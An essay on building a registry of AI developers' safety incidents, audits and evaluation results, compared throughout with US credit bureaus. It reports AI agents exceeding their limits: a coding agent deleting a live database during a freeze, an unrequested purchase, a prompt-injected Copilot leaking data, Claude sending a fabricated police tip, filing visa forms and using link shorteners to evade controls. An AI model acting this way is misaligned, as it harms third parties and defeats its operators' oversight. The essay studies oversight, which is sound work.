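# A shared registry of AI developers' safety incidents and audit results: can it be made as accurate as, or more accurate than, a US credit bureau?

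## What a credit bureau does and what a registry of AI developers would copy

A credit bureau is a company that collects records of people's borrowing from many lenders and sells reports based on those records. The three national bureaus in the United States are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. A lender who has never met an applicant can buy that person's repayment history from any of them almost instantly.

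No comparable service covers the companies that build AI systems. A hospital choosing an AI agent, an insurer pricing a policy for that hospital or a regulator deciding on a licence has to piece together a developer's safety record from news stories, company statements and scattered test scores. A registry would be a shared database of safety incidents, audit results and evaluation results, organized by developer. Could buyers, insurers and regulators trust its records at least as much as lenders trust a credit bureau's?

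The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that governs credit bureaus, already provides for three similar users. It lets a bureau give a report to a lender considering an application, an insurer underwriting a policy, or a government agency that must by law consider an applicant's finances before granting a licence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a 2013 guide for legislators.

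### One credit card, from the lender to the loan decision

Suppose a bank issues a credit card to Elizabeth Smith. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) explains what happens to her account next.

The bank is a furnisher, a party that supplies records. Once a month it sends the bureaus an electronic file covering its active accounts, usually in a common format called Metro 2. Smith's entry gives her name, address, date of birth, Social Security number, account type, credit limit, balance, how late she is, if at all, and up to 24 months of payment history. The industry calls this record of one account a trade line.

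Each bureau checks whether the records in the incoming file are plausible. It can flag a blank field, a balance above the credit limit or a new balance on a closed account. It does not call Smith to ask whether the balance is right or inspect the bank's bookkeeping, so it relies on the furnisher to report accurately.

The bureau then decides whose credit file the trade line belongs in, a step called matching. A credit file is everything the bureau holds on one person: identifying details, trade lines, debts in collection, public records such as bankruptcies, and a list of everyone who has viewed the file. In 2012 the average file covered 13 past and current debts. Matching can be difficult. The 2000 census counted more than 2.3 million Americans with the surname Smith, and Elizabeth may have signed her last application "Liz". The bureau's software picks the file that fits best, and a wrong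 pick can put her debts in a stranger's file.

When Smith applies for a car loan, the lender asks a bureau for her credit report, which is the part of her file that the bureau may sell, and usually buys a credit score with it. The most common scores rank borrowers by the chance that they will fall 90 days behind on a new loan within two years. The lender then decides whether to lend and at what rate. In an illustration from FICO, the main supplier of scoring models, a single card payment 30 days late lowers a score of 780 by 90 to 110 points. If Smith's report wrongly shows a late payment, she can file a dispute, a formal claim that a record is wrong or incomplete, which must then be investigated, usually by the bank that supplied the record.

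As of the 2012 paper, each bureau kept files on more than 200 million adults. About 10,000 furnishers sent updates on over 1.3 billion trade lines every month, and the ten largest furnishers supplied about 57% of them.

Newer figures are less complete. *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2023) reports that "tens of thousands of firms" share data each month, covering roughly nine in ten US adults. It is unclear whether the number of furnishers has grown since 2012 or the paper counts them more broadly. TransUnion counted 581.0 million bank credit cards in its US database for the last quarter of 2025, and 176.4 million people carrying a balance. But its *Form 10-K*, the annual report to investors for the same year, gives the number of its suppliers only as "thousands of sources". Complaints have an exact and recent count. The Consumer Financial Protection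 Bureau's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) gives almost 4.8 million about credit and consumer reporting in the 18 months to June 2025, about 3.9 million of them about the three national bureaus.

Nearly all of this sharing is voluntary for lenders, who have reasons both to report and not to. Gibbs and colleagues review a model in which banks join a bureau because only contributors may consult it. Lenders also know that borrowers pay more promptly when a late payment will show up on their record. But lenders that report must pay for the reporting systems, investigate disputes, and risk a rival using the bureau's marketing lists to poach good customers. Consumers generally do not choose to take part (Cooper 2023, *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues*), so the borrower, who is the one person with a reason to hide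 a missed payment, has no say in whether the bank reports it.

The law requires credit bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". This standard governs their conduct and sets no limit on the share of records that may be wrong, so a bureau can comply fully and still issue a report that contains an error. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has sued Experian, alleging that the company breached the standard and that, in handling disputes, it relied on furnishers it had evidence to distrust. A claim that an AI registry is "as accurate as a credit bureau" could therefore mean that its operator takes similar care, or that its records contain no more errors than a bureau's. An operator might well take similar care and still have more errors in its records.

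### What the registry would hold

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which a coding agent on Replit, a software-building platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave things alone. *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes an agent that bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. That would count too, even though the harm was trivial, because nobody had authorised the purchase.

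A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. If a permission check had blocked the Replit agent's command, that would have been a near miss.

Some cases fall between the two. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data. The product was on sale, but no one documented harm to a customer, so Kumar and colleagues classify the case as demonstrated rather than realized. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts events that "nearly cause" harm as incidents, so it puts many near misses in the same category as the Replit deletion. The Federation of American Scientists, which has proposed a national reporting hub, notes that no universally agreed definition exists and borrows separate terms, "AI incident" and "AI hazard", from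 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation.

The entry rule greatly affects how many records a registry holds. Kumar and colleagues' catalog has 487 records, of which only 184 involve realized harm. A registry that admitted only incidents with realized harm would exclude more than three-fifths of that catalog, even if it made no errors.

An audit result is an outside examiner's finding on how well a developer's claims, systems or practices meet a stated standard. Suppose a developer's published policy promises a safety test before every release, and an examiner finds from the company's records that it skipped the test for one release. That finding is an audit result even if the release hurt no one.

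An evaluation result is the outcome of a defined test run on a particular model under stated conditions. For example, AgentDojo is a test suite with 629 security cases that check whether an agent with access to tools follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the material it reads. An evaluation result from AgentDojo is the share of cases in which a named model, with named tools and settings, follows the attacker's instructions.

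### What exists already

Several collections of AI incidents already exist. The oldest of the well-known ones is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began work on in 2018. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes it as a collection of incidents that have appeared in the news media. The OECD runs a monitor that clusters news stories. AIAAIC, an independent project, curates incidents and controversies by hand, and a tracker at MIT relabels the AI Incident Database's records. There are also separate reporting forms for narrower purposes. MITRE, a US research organisation, takes reports of attacks on AI systems, and Mozilla's 0DIN pays people who find flaws and puts them in touch with the vendor.

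Kumar and colleagues' catalog draws on the widest mix of these sources and is a good example of collecting records without furnishers. The compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the existing databases. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. They required every record to have a retrievable source and a quotation establishing that the event happened.

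Their figures allow a rough comparison with the credit bureaus. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 75 trace back first to a single website, and about half trace back to ten websites. That is close to the 57% that the ten largest furnishers supply to a credit bureau. But the coverage is very different, because a big bank reports nearly all of its accounts, good and bad, every month, while a security blog publishes what its author looked for and found.

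The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now require developers to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones, according to *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build a federated system of incident data around the database, but concedes that after eight years this "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

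No one appears to have joined the incidents, audits and tests into one file per developer. The AI Incident Database partly files by company, through an "Entities" view on its site, but it collects incident reports. Kumar and colleagues connected incidents with tests in one worked example, mapping InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases, onto their catalog. The cases covered three of the catalog's twelve attack surfaces, and every case involved an attacker, but the catalog also holds 92 failures that no attacker triggered. A model could therefore pass all 1,054 tests and still delete someone's database without being attacked. This is the best argument for keeping incidents and test results in one file, although the comparison sorts them by how systems fail and not by the company responsible.

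Proposals have come closer to such a registry than products have, and together they cover all the parts of a developer's file, though in separate papers. *Towards an AI Accountability Policy* (2023) suggests publishing standardized audits and benchmark results in a public registry so that buyers could compare competing systems. *AI Model Registries* (2024) suggests national databases of the most advanced models, with safety-relevant information that developers would have to file before release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harms after release and treats outside evaluation as a separate tool.

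### Where the comparison holds

A registry of AI developers could copy much of the credit bureaus' system with modest changes, including a common reporting format, a way to match records to the right company, a right to dispute records and a duty to follow reasonable procedures. The difficulty comes from the kinds of subjects and events the registry would cover.

A credit bureau has far too many records for people to read. At one minute each, a single month's trade line updates would take one person about 2,500 years of nonstop reading. A registry would cover perhaps a few dozen large developers, so its staff could read everything, which gives it a real chance of checking its records better than the bureaus do. Kumar and colleagues had a second reviewer check all 487 of their records, though they admit a weakness in this check, which is that the reviewer could see the first person's labels.

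An AI registry's events are much harder to work with. Smith's card produces one observation a month, always in the same form, and the file keeps the good months along with the bad, so one late payment in 24 is a meaningful rate. AI incidents such as a deleted database and an unwanted carton of eggs have no common unit, and no incident database records the millions of tasks that went fine. Kumar and colleagues refuse to calculate failure rates from their catalog because they have no measure of exposure, the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred.

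A bank that records Smith's missed payment is reporting on somebody else, whereas an AI developer would mostly be reporting on itself. McGregor explains that a developer might prefer not to, because a plaintiff's lawyer could use a candid written account of a harm against it. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, told Bloomberg Government that reporting instead helps a company, because one that reports and fixes its failures has evidence of due diligence. Her argument seems right for an incident that will become public anyway, but it is less persuasive for one that only the developer knows about.

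Credit bureaus have faced a version of this problem. Some credit repair companies pose as furnishers and report invented loans as repaid on time to raise their clients' scores. Bureaus treat a furnisher with a stake in the subject's record as a fraud risk and screen for it. Furnishers to an AI registry would normally have such a stake, so the registry should not copy the bureaus' habit of taking furnishers at their word.

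| | Credit bureau | Registry of AI developers | Does the bureau's method carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record format | Metro 2, which most furnishers use | No common format yet | Yes, once furnishers agree on one |
| Correction | Subject files a dispute | Developer, auditor or victim could file one | Yes, with a different investigator |
| Accuracy duty | Reasonable procedures, by law | None unless a law or contract creates it | Yes |
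| Subjects | Over 200 million people | Perhaps a few dozen companies | No: staff can read every file |
| Events | Monthly payments, alike, good months included | Rare and unlike, mostly failures | No: counts need exposure and context |
| Main source of records | Lenders, about their borrowers | Developers, about themselves | No: outsiders must check what comes in and what is missing |

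## Deciding which incidents are reported, and by whom

Before a credit bureau accepts records from a new furnisher, it confirms that the company is a real business with a legitimate reason to report debts, partly to keep out credit repair companies that would report invented loans. It also asks for trial files to see whether they load properly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau treats this vetting and the screening of the data as one stage of the bureaus' work.

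The furnisher then reports in the Metro 2 format. According to *Metro 2® Format for Credit Reporting*, a page from CDIA, the bureaus' trade association, banks, credit unions, retailers and car finance companies all use the format, and generally only furnishers and their data processors can get access to it. Metro 2 has no legal force of its own. NCLC, a consumer-law nonprofit, reviewed several dozen court decisions and found that most treat Metro 2 as a private industry guide. A lender that departs from it is liable only if the departure would materially mislead a user of the report.

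Software then screens each file for blank fields, contradictions and duplicates, such as the same card listed twice. It cannot catch a mistake in the bank's own ledger, because the incorrect entry will still be correctly formatted in Metro 2.

An AI registry could copy all of this cheaply. It could verify who is filing, reject a report that dates the detection of an incident before the incident itself, and flag two reports as possible duplicates if they give the same model, victim and hour. But these checks can't detect incidents that nobody reports.

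A credit bureau can detect some missing data because accounts persist from month to month. If a bank sends a million accounts in March and 600,000 in April, the bureau can see that something has gone wrong and ask about it. But if a developer files three incidents in March and none in April, it may have had no incidents in April, or it may have stopped looking for them. The registry could partly fix this by requiring developers to file every month, even when they have nothing to report, and to state how many agent runs they reviewed and how they reviewed them. Someone at the company would then have to sign a statement that nothing happened, which is riskier than staying silent.

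### When the developer writes its own file

Developers would mostly report on themselves, and a developer is often the only party that knows about an incident. Unreported incidents would therefore be a bigger problem for the registry than wrong or misfiled records, which are the main concern for credit bureaus.

A record can be missing because the developer knows about an incident but doesn't report it. In May 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Google's Gemini model guessed credentials and got into the websites of three real companies. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a summary of the press coverage in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a post on a small site that tracks AI misbehaviour.

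A record can also be missing because the developer doesn't know about the incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the safeguards on the platforms where Anthropic's contractors rate its models' answers. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. But in its risk report it admits to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it retroactively raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. An outside tip revealed a separate failure on the same platforms in April 2026.

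These two causes need different remedies. Legal protection might persuade a company to report incidents it knows about, but it will not help the company detect incidents it has missed.

Reporting laws have so far done little about either. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes that the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI firms themselves and the companies that the firms' agents had broken into.

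### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms. Three of them require actual harm:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results
- a developer loses control of a model, with the same result
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident

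The remaining form does not require anyone to have been harmed. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

California's definition of a reportable incident sets a very high bar. According to GovAI, California officials concluded that even the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents did not meet it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definition but gives developers much less time to report.

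The EU's AI Act sets a somewhat lower threshold for reporting. Its definition of a "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The accompanying code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines and includes serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories are also asked to provide follow-up reports, a root cause, and any related pattern of near misses. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident.

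In October 2026 three US agencies, the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. This voluntary guidance sets a very different threshold. It uses the US government's current term "super intelligence", or SI, for what most other sources call AI. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and this breaches a policy or weakens a safeguard that its operator relies on to define the task or keep humans in charge. The policy can be explicit or implicit, and an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

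| | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from learning of the incident | A yearly report from the office |
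| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No routine publication |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | As under the Act | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | No routine publication |
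| US practices of October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, if they choose to | Control incidents; the guidance also defines near misses | Affected parties, government and the public | No binding deadline | Whatever the company shares |

The definitions give odd results for familiar cases. The Replit agent that deleted a live database during a freeze fits the US definition of a control incident well. The unwanted egg purchase might fit too, since the agencies list unauthorized financial transactions as an example, but it is probably too small to count as "significant". The Copilot email attack does not fit, because the agencies treat an action as instructed even if an attacker planted the instruction. California's law would not require a report on any of these cases.

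So a registry that took only the reports state laws require would be nearly empty, and readers could infer very little from that about how safe the developers are. A registry built on the October definition would fill up, but unevenly, because the agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and leave a common severity score for future work. One developer could easily report a near miss that another would not count as an event at all. For developers' files to be comparable, the registry has to set the threshold itself.

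The White House has told AI companies that they must report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, instructed the companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. The force's leaders told Axios that the process "is not optional", according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning from a week later that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

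It is unclear what a company risks by ignoring this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that, as of early September, Congress had passed no law on what counts as an incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate. The administration's AI framework also lacked a process for public reporting. The ten practices the agencies published in October remain voluntary. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists sharing incident information as an area for future work.

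Developers don't have to be the only furnishers. California's reporting channel is open to the public, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers. The federal practices call for companies to let outsiders report incidents to them through a dedicated channel. The April tip to Anthropic suggests that such channels are useful. But outsiders can report only what they can see, which may be very little, as the best-documented case of 2026 shows.

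### The police tip and the visa applications

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, someone sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide, leaving no name or contact details. The writer claimed to have seen a person "matching the description" near the scene, but the website had given no description.

Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the tip. Bot Mutiny recounts that the company had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator.

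Anthropic found the submission on September 28. TechCrunch and the BBC reported that it told the police on October 7, but Anthropic's own report, published on October 9, gives the date as October 8. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

The same report also covered 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had filed on a State Department form, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. None had been processed when reviewers found them, and Anthropic notified US officials in early October. The May application therefore went unreported for at least four months. Catching it promptly might have prevented the 19 in August.

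A record with a single date would badly misrepresent these events. If the registry filed everything under October 9, a chart of Anthropic's incidents would show a terrible October and a quiet summer, which is roughly backwards. If it filed the police tip under July 18 alone, a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had sat on the story for twelve weeks. The separate dates are much more informative:

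| Interval for the police tip | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence to detection | 72 days | How well the developer monitors its agents |
| Detection to telling the police | 9 or 10 days | How quickly it tells the people affected |
| Telling the police to publication | 1 or 2 days | How quickly it tells everyone else |

Almost all of the delay was in detection, which reporting deadlines do not limit. California's deadline runs from discovery and New York's from when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. If the police tip had been serious enough for these laws to apply, and Anthropic had told the state when it told the police, its report would have come at least 81 days after the event. It would still have met California's 15-day deadline comfortably, but missed New York's 72-hour deadline by about a week. The voluntary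 reporting deadlines that OpenAI adopted in September 2026 raise the same issue, since outsiders can check whether a deadline was met only if they know when the period began.

SB 53 requires California's incident form to collect four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies for reporting, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the form to ask when the incident was detected or when the victim heard about it. The EU's code asks for the incident's start and end dates, which is better, but it also omits the detection date.

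Credit reporting has long dealt with a version of this problem with separate Metro 2 fields for when an account opened, when the borrower first fell behind, when the account closed and what date the information describes. The date of first delinquency matters most, because the law requires most bad debts to leave a credit report about seven years after the original default. Without that field, a debt collector who bought a six-year-old debt could report it as new and keep it on Smith's file for years longer.

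The Anthropic cases also show that a count of incidents depends heavily on where a company looks. According to Slashdot, the company had previously concentrated its reviews on cybersecurity tests, and it found the new cases after extending the reviews to other tasks with internet access. It had reported three incidents from an earlier review of 141,006 runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, asked which models, dates and types of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A registry should ask every developer the same questions, because three incidents among 141,006 runs of one kind of test are very weak evidence about the tests that nobody reviewed.

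Probably no one else could have filed these records first. The police had the tip from the start, but nothing in it showed that an AI had written it, and the form allowed blank contact fields, so there was nobody to trace. In another case, a Claude model obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the usual fee, which may have looked like ordinary traffic to the agency. Several models also used link shorteners to get around a length limit on the web addresses they could request. The only control they evaded was Anthropic's, so no outsider would have had any reason to notice.

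Severity ratings need as much care as dates. Before finishing its full assessment, Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found so far "had minimal real-world impact" and rated them less severe than the summer's cybersecurity incidents. The police found no sign of a breach but stressed how serious it was for an AI to pose as someone with knowledge of a killing. Both views are reasonable, but they measure different things, so the registry should record each assessment and who made it, and should not let the developer's rating stand as the only one.

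### Why a developer might keep quiet

As McGregor points out, plaintiffs can use a candid written account against a developer, because ordinary US civil procedure lets them demand relevant internal documents before a trial. A log showing that a filter was off hurts the company's case, but a memo in which an engineer explains that everyone knew it was off hurts it far more. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise staff to write less down, which makes the incident harder for the company and anyone else to investigate.

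Caroline Jeanmarie's reply, that a record of reporting and fixing failures is evidence of diligence, works only if the truth is likely to come out anyway. A little arithmetic shows how likely it has to be. Let C be the cost of the event becoming public, in lawsuits and lost customers. Let F be the extra penalty for having hidden it, and p the chance that someone finds out. Reporting costs C for certain. Hiding costs C + F with probability p. A company that cares only about money will report when

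C < p(C + F), or equivalently p > C / (C + F).

Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a company $10 million, and being caught hiding it would add a $1 million penalty, the most that SB 53 allows per violation. Reporting would then make financial sense only if the company thought the chance of exposure was above 91%. If the scandal of a cover-up brought the total penalty to $10 million, the threshold would fall to 50%. Companies also care about their reputation with regulators and staff, and some disclose things they could probably have hidden, as Anthropic seems to have done in its report on the link shorteners. But a registry should also work with developers that are less forthcoming.

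**Safe harbors.** A safe harbor protects a company that reports early and candidly, and GovAI recommends trying out such arrangements. It lowers the cost of reporting an incident but not the cost of being caught hiding one. If a safe harbor cut the cost of reporting from $10 million to $2 million, and being caught still cost $11 million, reporting would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of being caught was above 18%, rather than 91%. A company confident that nobody would find out would still keep quiet.

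A regulator can promise not to fine a company that reports an incident, but that promise does not bind the private plaintiffs whom McGregor's developers fear. Protecting the report itself from use in lawsuits would take legislation. Federal law already bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, though the underlying facts remain available to plaintiffs. That limit seems right, because a broader shield would take a remedy away from people whom AI systems have harmed. Even a well-designed safe harbor would not have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the police tip.

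**Near-miss reporting.** GovAI would also make near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, testing and internal use. Including tests is worthwhile, because the police tip, the visa applications and the Hugging Face break-in all came from tests. The case for including near misses is less clear. Developers risk less by disclosing them, since there is usually no victim to sue, but outsiders almost never see them, so p is also very low.

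The best source of near-miss reports may be monitoring software. Anthropic has built tools that detect and block the behaviours it disclosed, and in a retest they blocked every published case. Each block in real use could generate a record automatically, without anyone having to decide whether to file it. That would be the closest thing an AI registry has to a credit bureau's monthly trade line. But completeness is the share of reportable events that are in the registry, so a rule that makes thousands of near misses reportable can increase the number of records while lowering completeness. A developer with sensitive monitors would also look worse than one with none. The registry should therefore record near misses and incidents separately and measure completeness for each.

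**Independent investigations.** GovAI wants outside investigators to examine serious incidents and near misses. Neither California's law nor the EU's requires this, and the investigations that followed the summer's incidents were voluntary and limited in scope. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure in Anthropic's October report but called for credible third-party verification.

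An investigation that starts only after a company has reported something will mostly improve an existing record. It can add missing records if the investigators are allowed to search the logs for similar events, as Anthropic did when it widened its own review. Two less prominent items on GovAI's list may do more to make the registry complete. One would specify what data developers must preserve, and the other would require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it. If Claude's web traffic had carried a mark that the police website could detect, the police might have known in July what Anthropic learned in late September. Such measures raise p and also shorten the time to detection, which no safe harbor can do.

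**Protected reporting in aviation.** The usual model for protected reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and close calls, and NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees the reports. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a licence suspension, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected more than two million reports, so people will evidently describe their own errors under conditions like these.

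NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is a poor model for a registry organised by developer. It attracts many reports because NASA removes the names of people and organisations, and deletes or makes vague any dates that might identify someone. An AI registry needs the organisations' names and the dates. The system also cannot show how often any kind of error occurs, because nobody knows how many people chose not to report.

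A registry could reasonably combine confidential and named reporting. Near misses with no outside victim would go into a confidential pool, and the operator would publish the lessons without naming the company. Incidents that reach an outside party, such as the police tip, would go into the developer's named file, which anyone could read, though plaintiffs would face limits on how they could use the report. This would probably make both collections more complete. It would also give developers a reason to classify incidents as near misses, so the operator, rather than the developer, would have to decide which events belong in the pool.

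### A minimum incident record

A usable record needs more than SB 53's four items but should be short enough for a developer to file within days and correct later. It should keep conflicting dates side by side and show who supplied each entry. A record of the police tip might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic |
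| Setting | Automated test: invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages | Anthropic |
| Limits in force | No logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases or destructive submissions; no rule on forms | Anthropic |
| Event | Sent a fabricated homicide tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com | Anthropic and the police |
| Date of occurrence | July 18, 2026, 11:27 p.m. | Police |
| Date of detection | September 28, 2026 | Press report |
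| Means of detection | Review of transcripts | Anthropic |
| Date affected party told | October 7 or October 8, 2026 | Press reports; Anthropic |
| Date government told | Early October 2026 | Press report |
| Date of publication | October 9, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Outcome | Went to spam; no investigator received it; no sign of a breach | Police |
| Severity | "Minimal real-world impact"; delay "unacceptable" | Anthropic; police |
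| Classification | Probably a control incident under the US practices; below California's threshold | Registry staff |
| Response | Live internet access off for internal evaluations; new blocking tools | Anthropic |
| Related records | Visa applications of May and August 2026 | Registry staff |

The classification is only probable because Claude broke no explicit rule about forms. But the US definition also covers implicit policies, and the agencies give unauthorized communication with outside parties as an example.

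The police can confirm the time, the text and the outcome from their own system. The description of the test, the instructions and the detection date come only from Anthropic, so an outside examiner should ask for the logs behind those entries first.

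## Recording audit and evaluation results

Anyone looking at a credit card account would record the same thing about a payment, because the amount and due date are set and the account shows whether the money arrived on time. But two competent examiners can test the same AI model and get very different results without either making a mistake.

Evaluation results can seem to conflict partly because evaluators use different standards. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the government's hardest simulated cyberattack in every completed run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a different set of challenges, on which the model solved 63% of the easy ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top "Elite" tier. A registry could therefore truthfully report that GPT-6 Astra passed or failed the hardest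 tests, depending on which evaluation it used.

The model version matters too. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier AISI simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version with the same name completed it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance. The registry should therefore record the counts, not just the percentages.

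Results also depend on the scope of the examination, the access the developer gives and the date of the examination. A developer runs many systems, including previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An examiner can assess the public product correctly and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. The developer can also loosen a filter or add a tool overnight without changing the product's name.

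### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would assign each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how confident they are in its conclusions.

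| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | Example of a registry entry | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, through an API; a few internal documents | "Three weeks of testing found no evidence that this system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack" | Staff may not follow the documents; other systems may be riskier |
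| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, logs, past incidents, staff in several departments | "The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release policy" | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; up to several million dollars a year | Everything, including model weights and relevant internal messages | "Computing records show no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
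| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

AAL-1 was achievable when the proposal came out in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues count nonprofit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples of an AAL-1 audit. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

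A higher AAL means the auditor is more confident in the finding, even if the finding is that a developer's safeguards are terrible. A buyer used to credit scores could easily mistake AAL-3 for a better grade than AAL-1, so the registry should print the finding first and the level after it.

The levels also affect how well audits can compensate for developers reporting on themselves. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. Auditors would normally see information on past incidents only at AAL-2 and above, so AAL-2 is probably the lowest level at which anyone could compare a developer's internal logs with what it filed. But AAL-2 audits are much better at catching carelessness than deliberate concealment.

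### What an entry should contain

Brundage and colleagues want an audit report to state its scope, anything it left out and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions and reasoning, and the auditor's reservations. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends giving enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, to repeat it. A registry entry can be much shorter than these reports, but it also needs to describe the arrangement between examiner and developer. Eleven fields would probably be enough: examiner, who paid, who chose the scope, access (with any assurance level), standard, model version, conditions, finding, reservations, expiry date and developer's reply.

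The scope field matters because a developer can get a good result by choosing what the examiner looks at. An audit of Anthropic's public product, for instance, would probably have missed the filters that were off on its contractors' platforms. Brundage and colleagues would let the company reply to a draft by correcting factual errors and, where appropriate, would include its objections and the auditor's answers in the final record.

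Some developers would struggle to fill in even the first field. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments of its models without naming the examiners. The registry should record such a statement as the developer's own claim until the examiner confirms it.

The finding also needs a fixed vocabulary. Take again the developer that promises a safety test before every release. If an auditor is hired to check a year of releases, the outcome could be any of these:

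- **Passed:** the company ran the test before every release.
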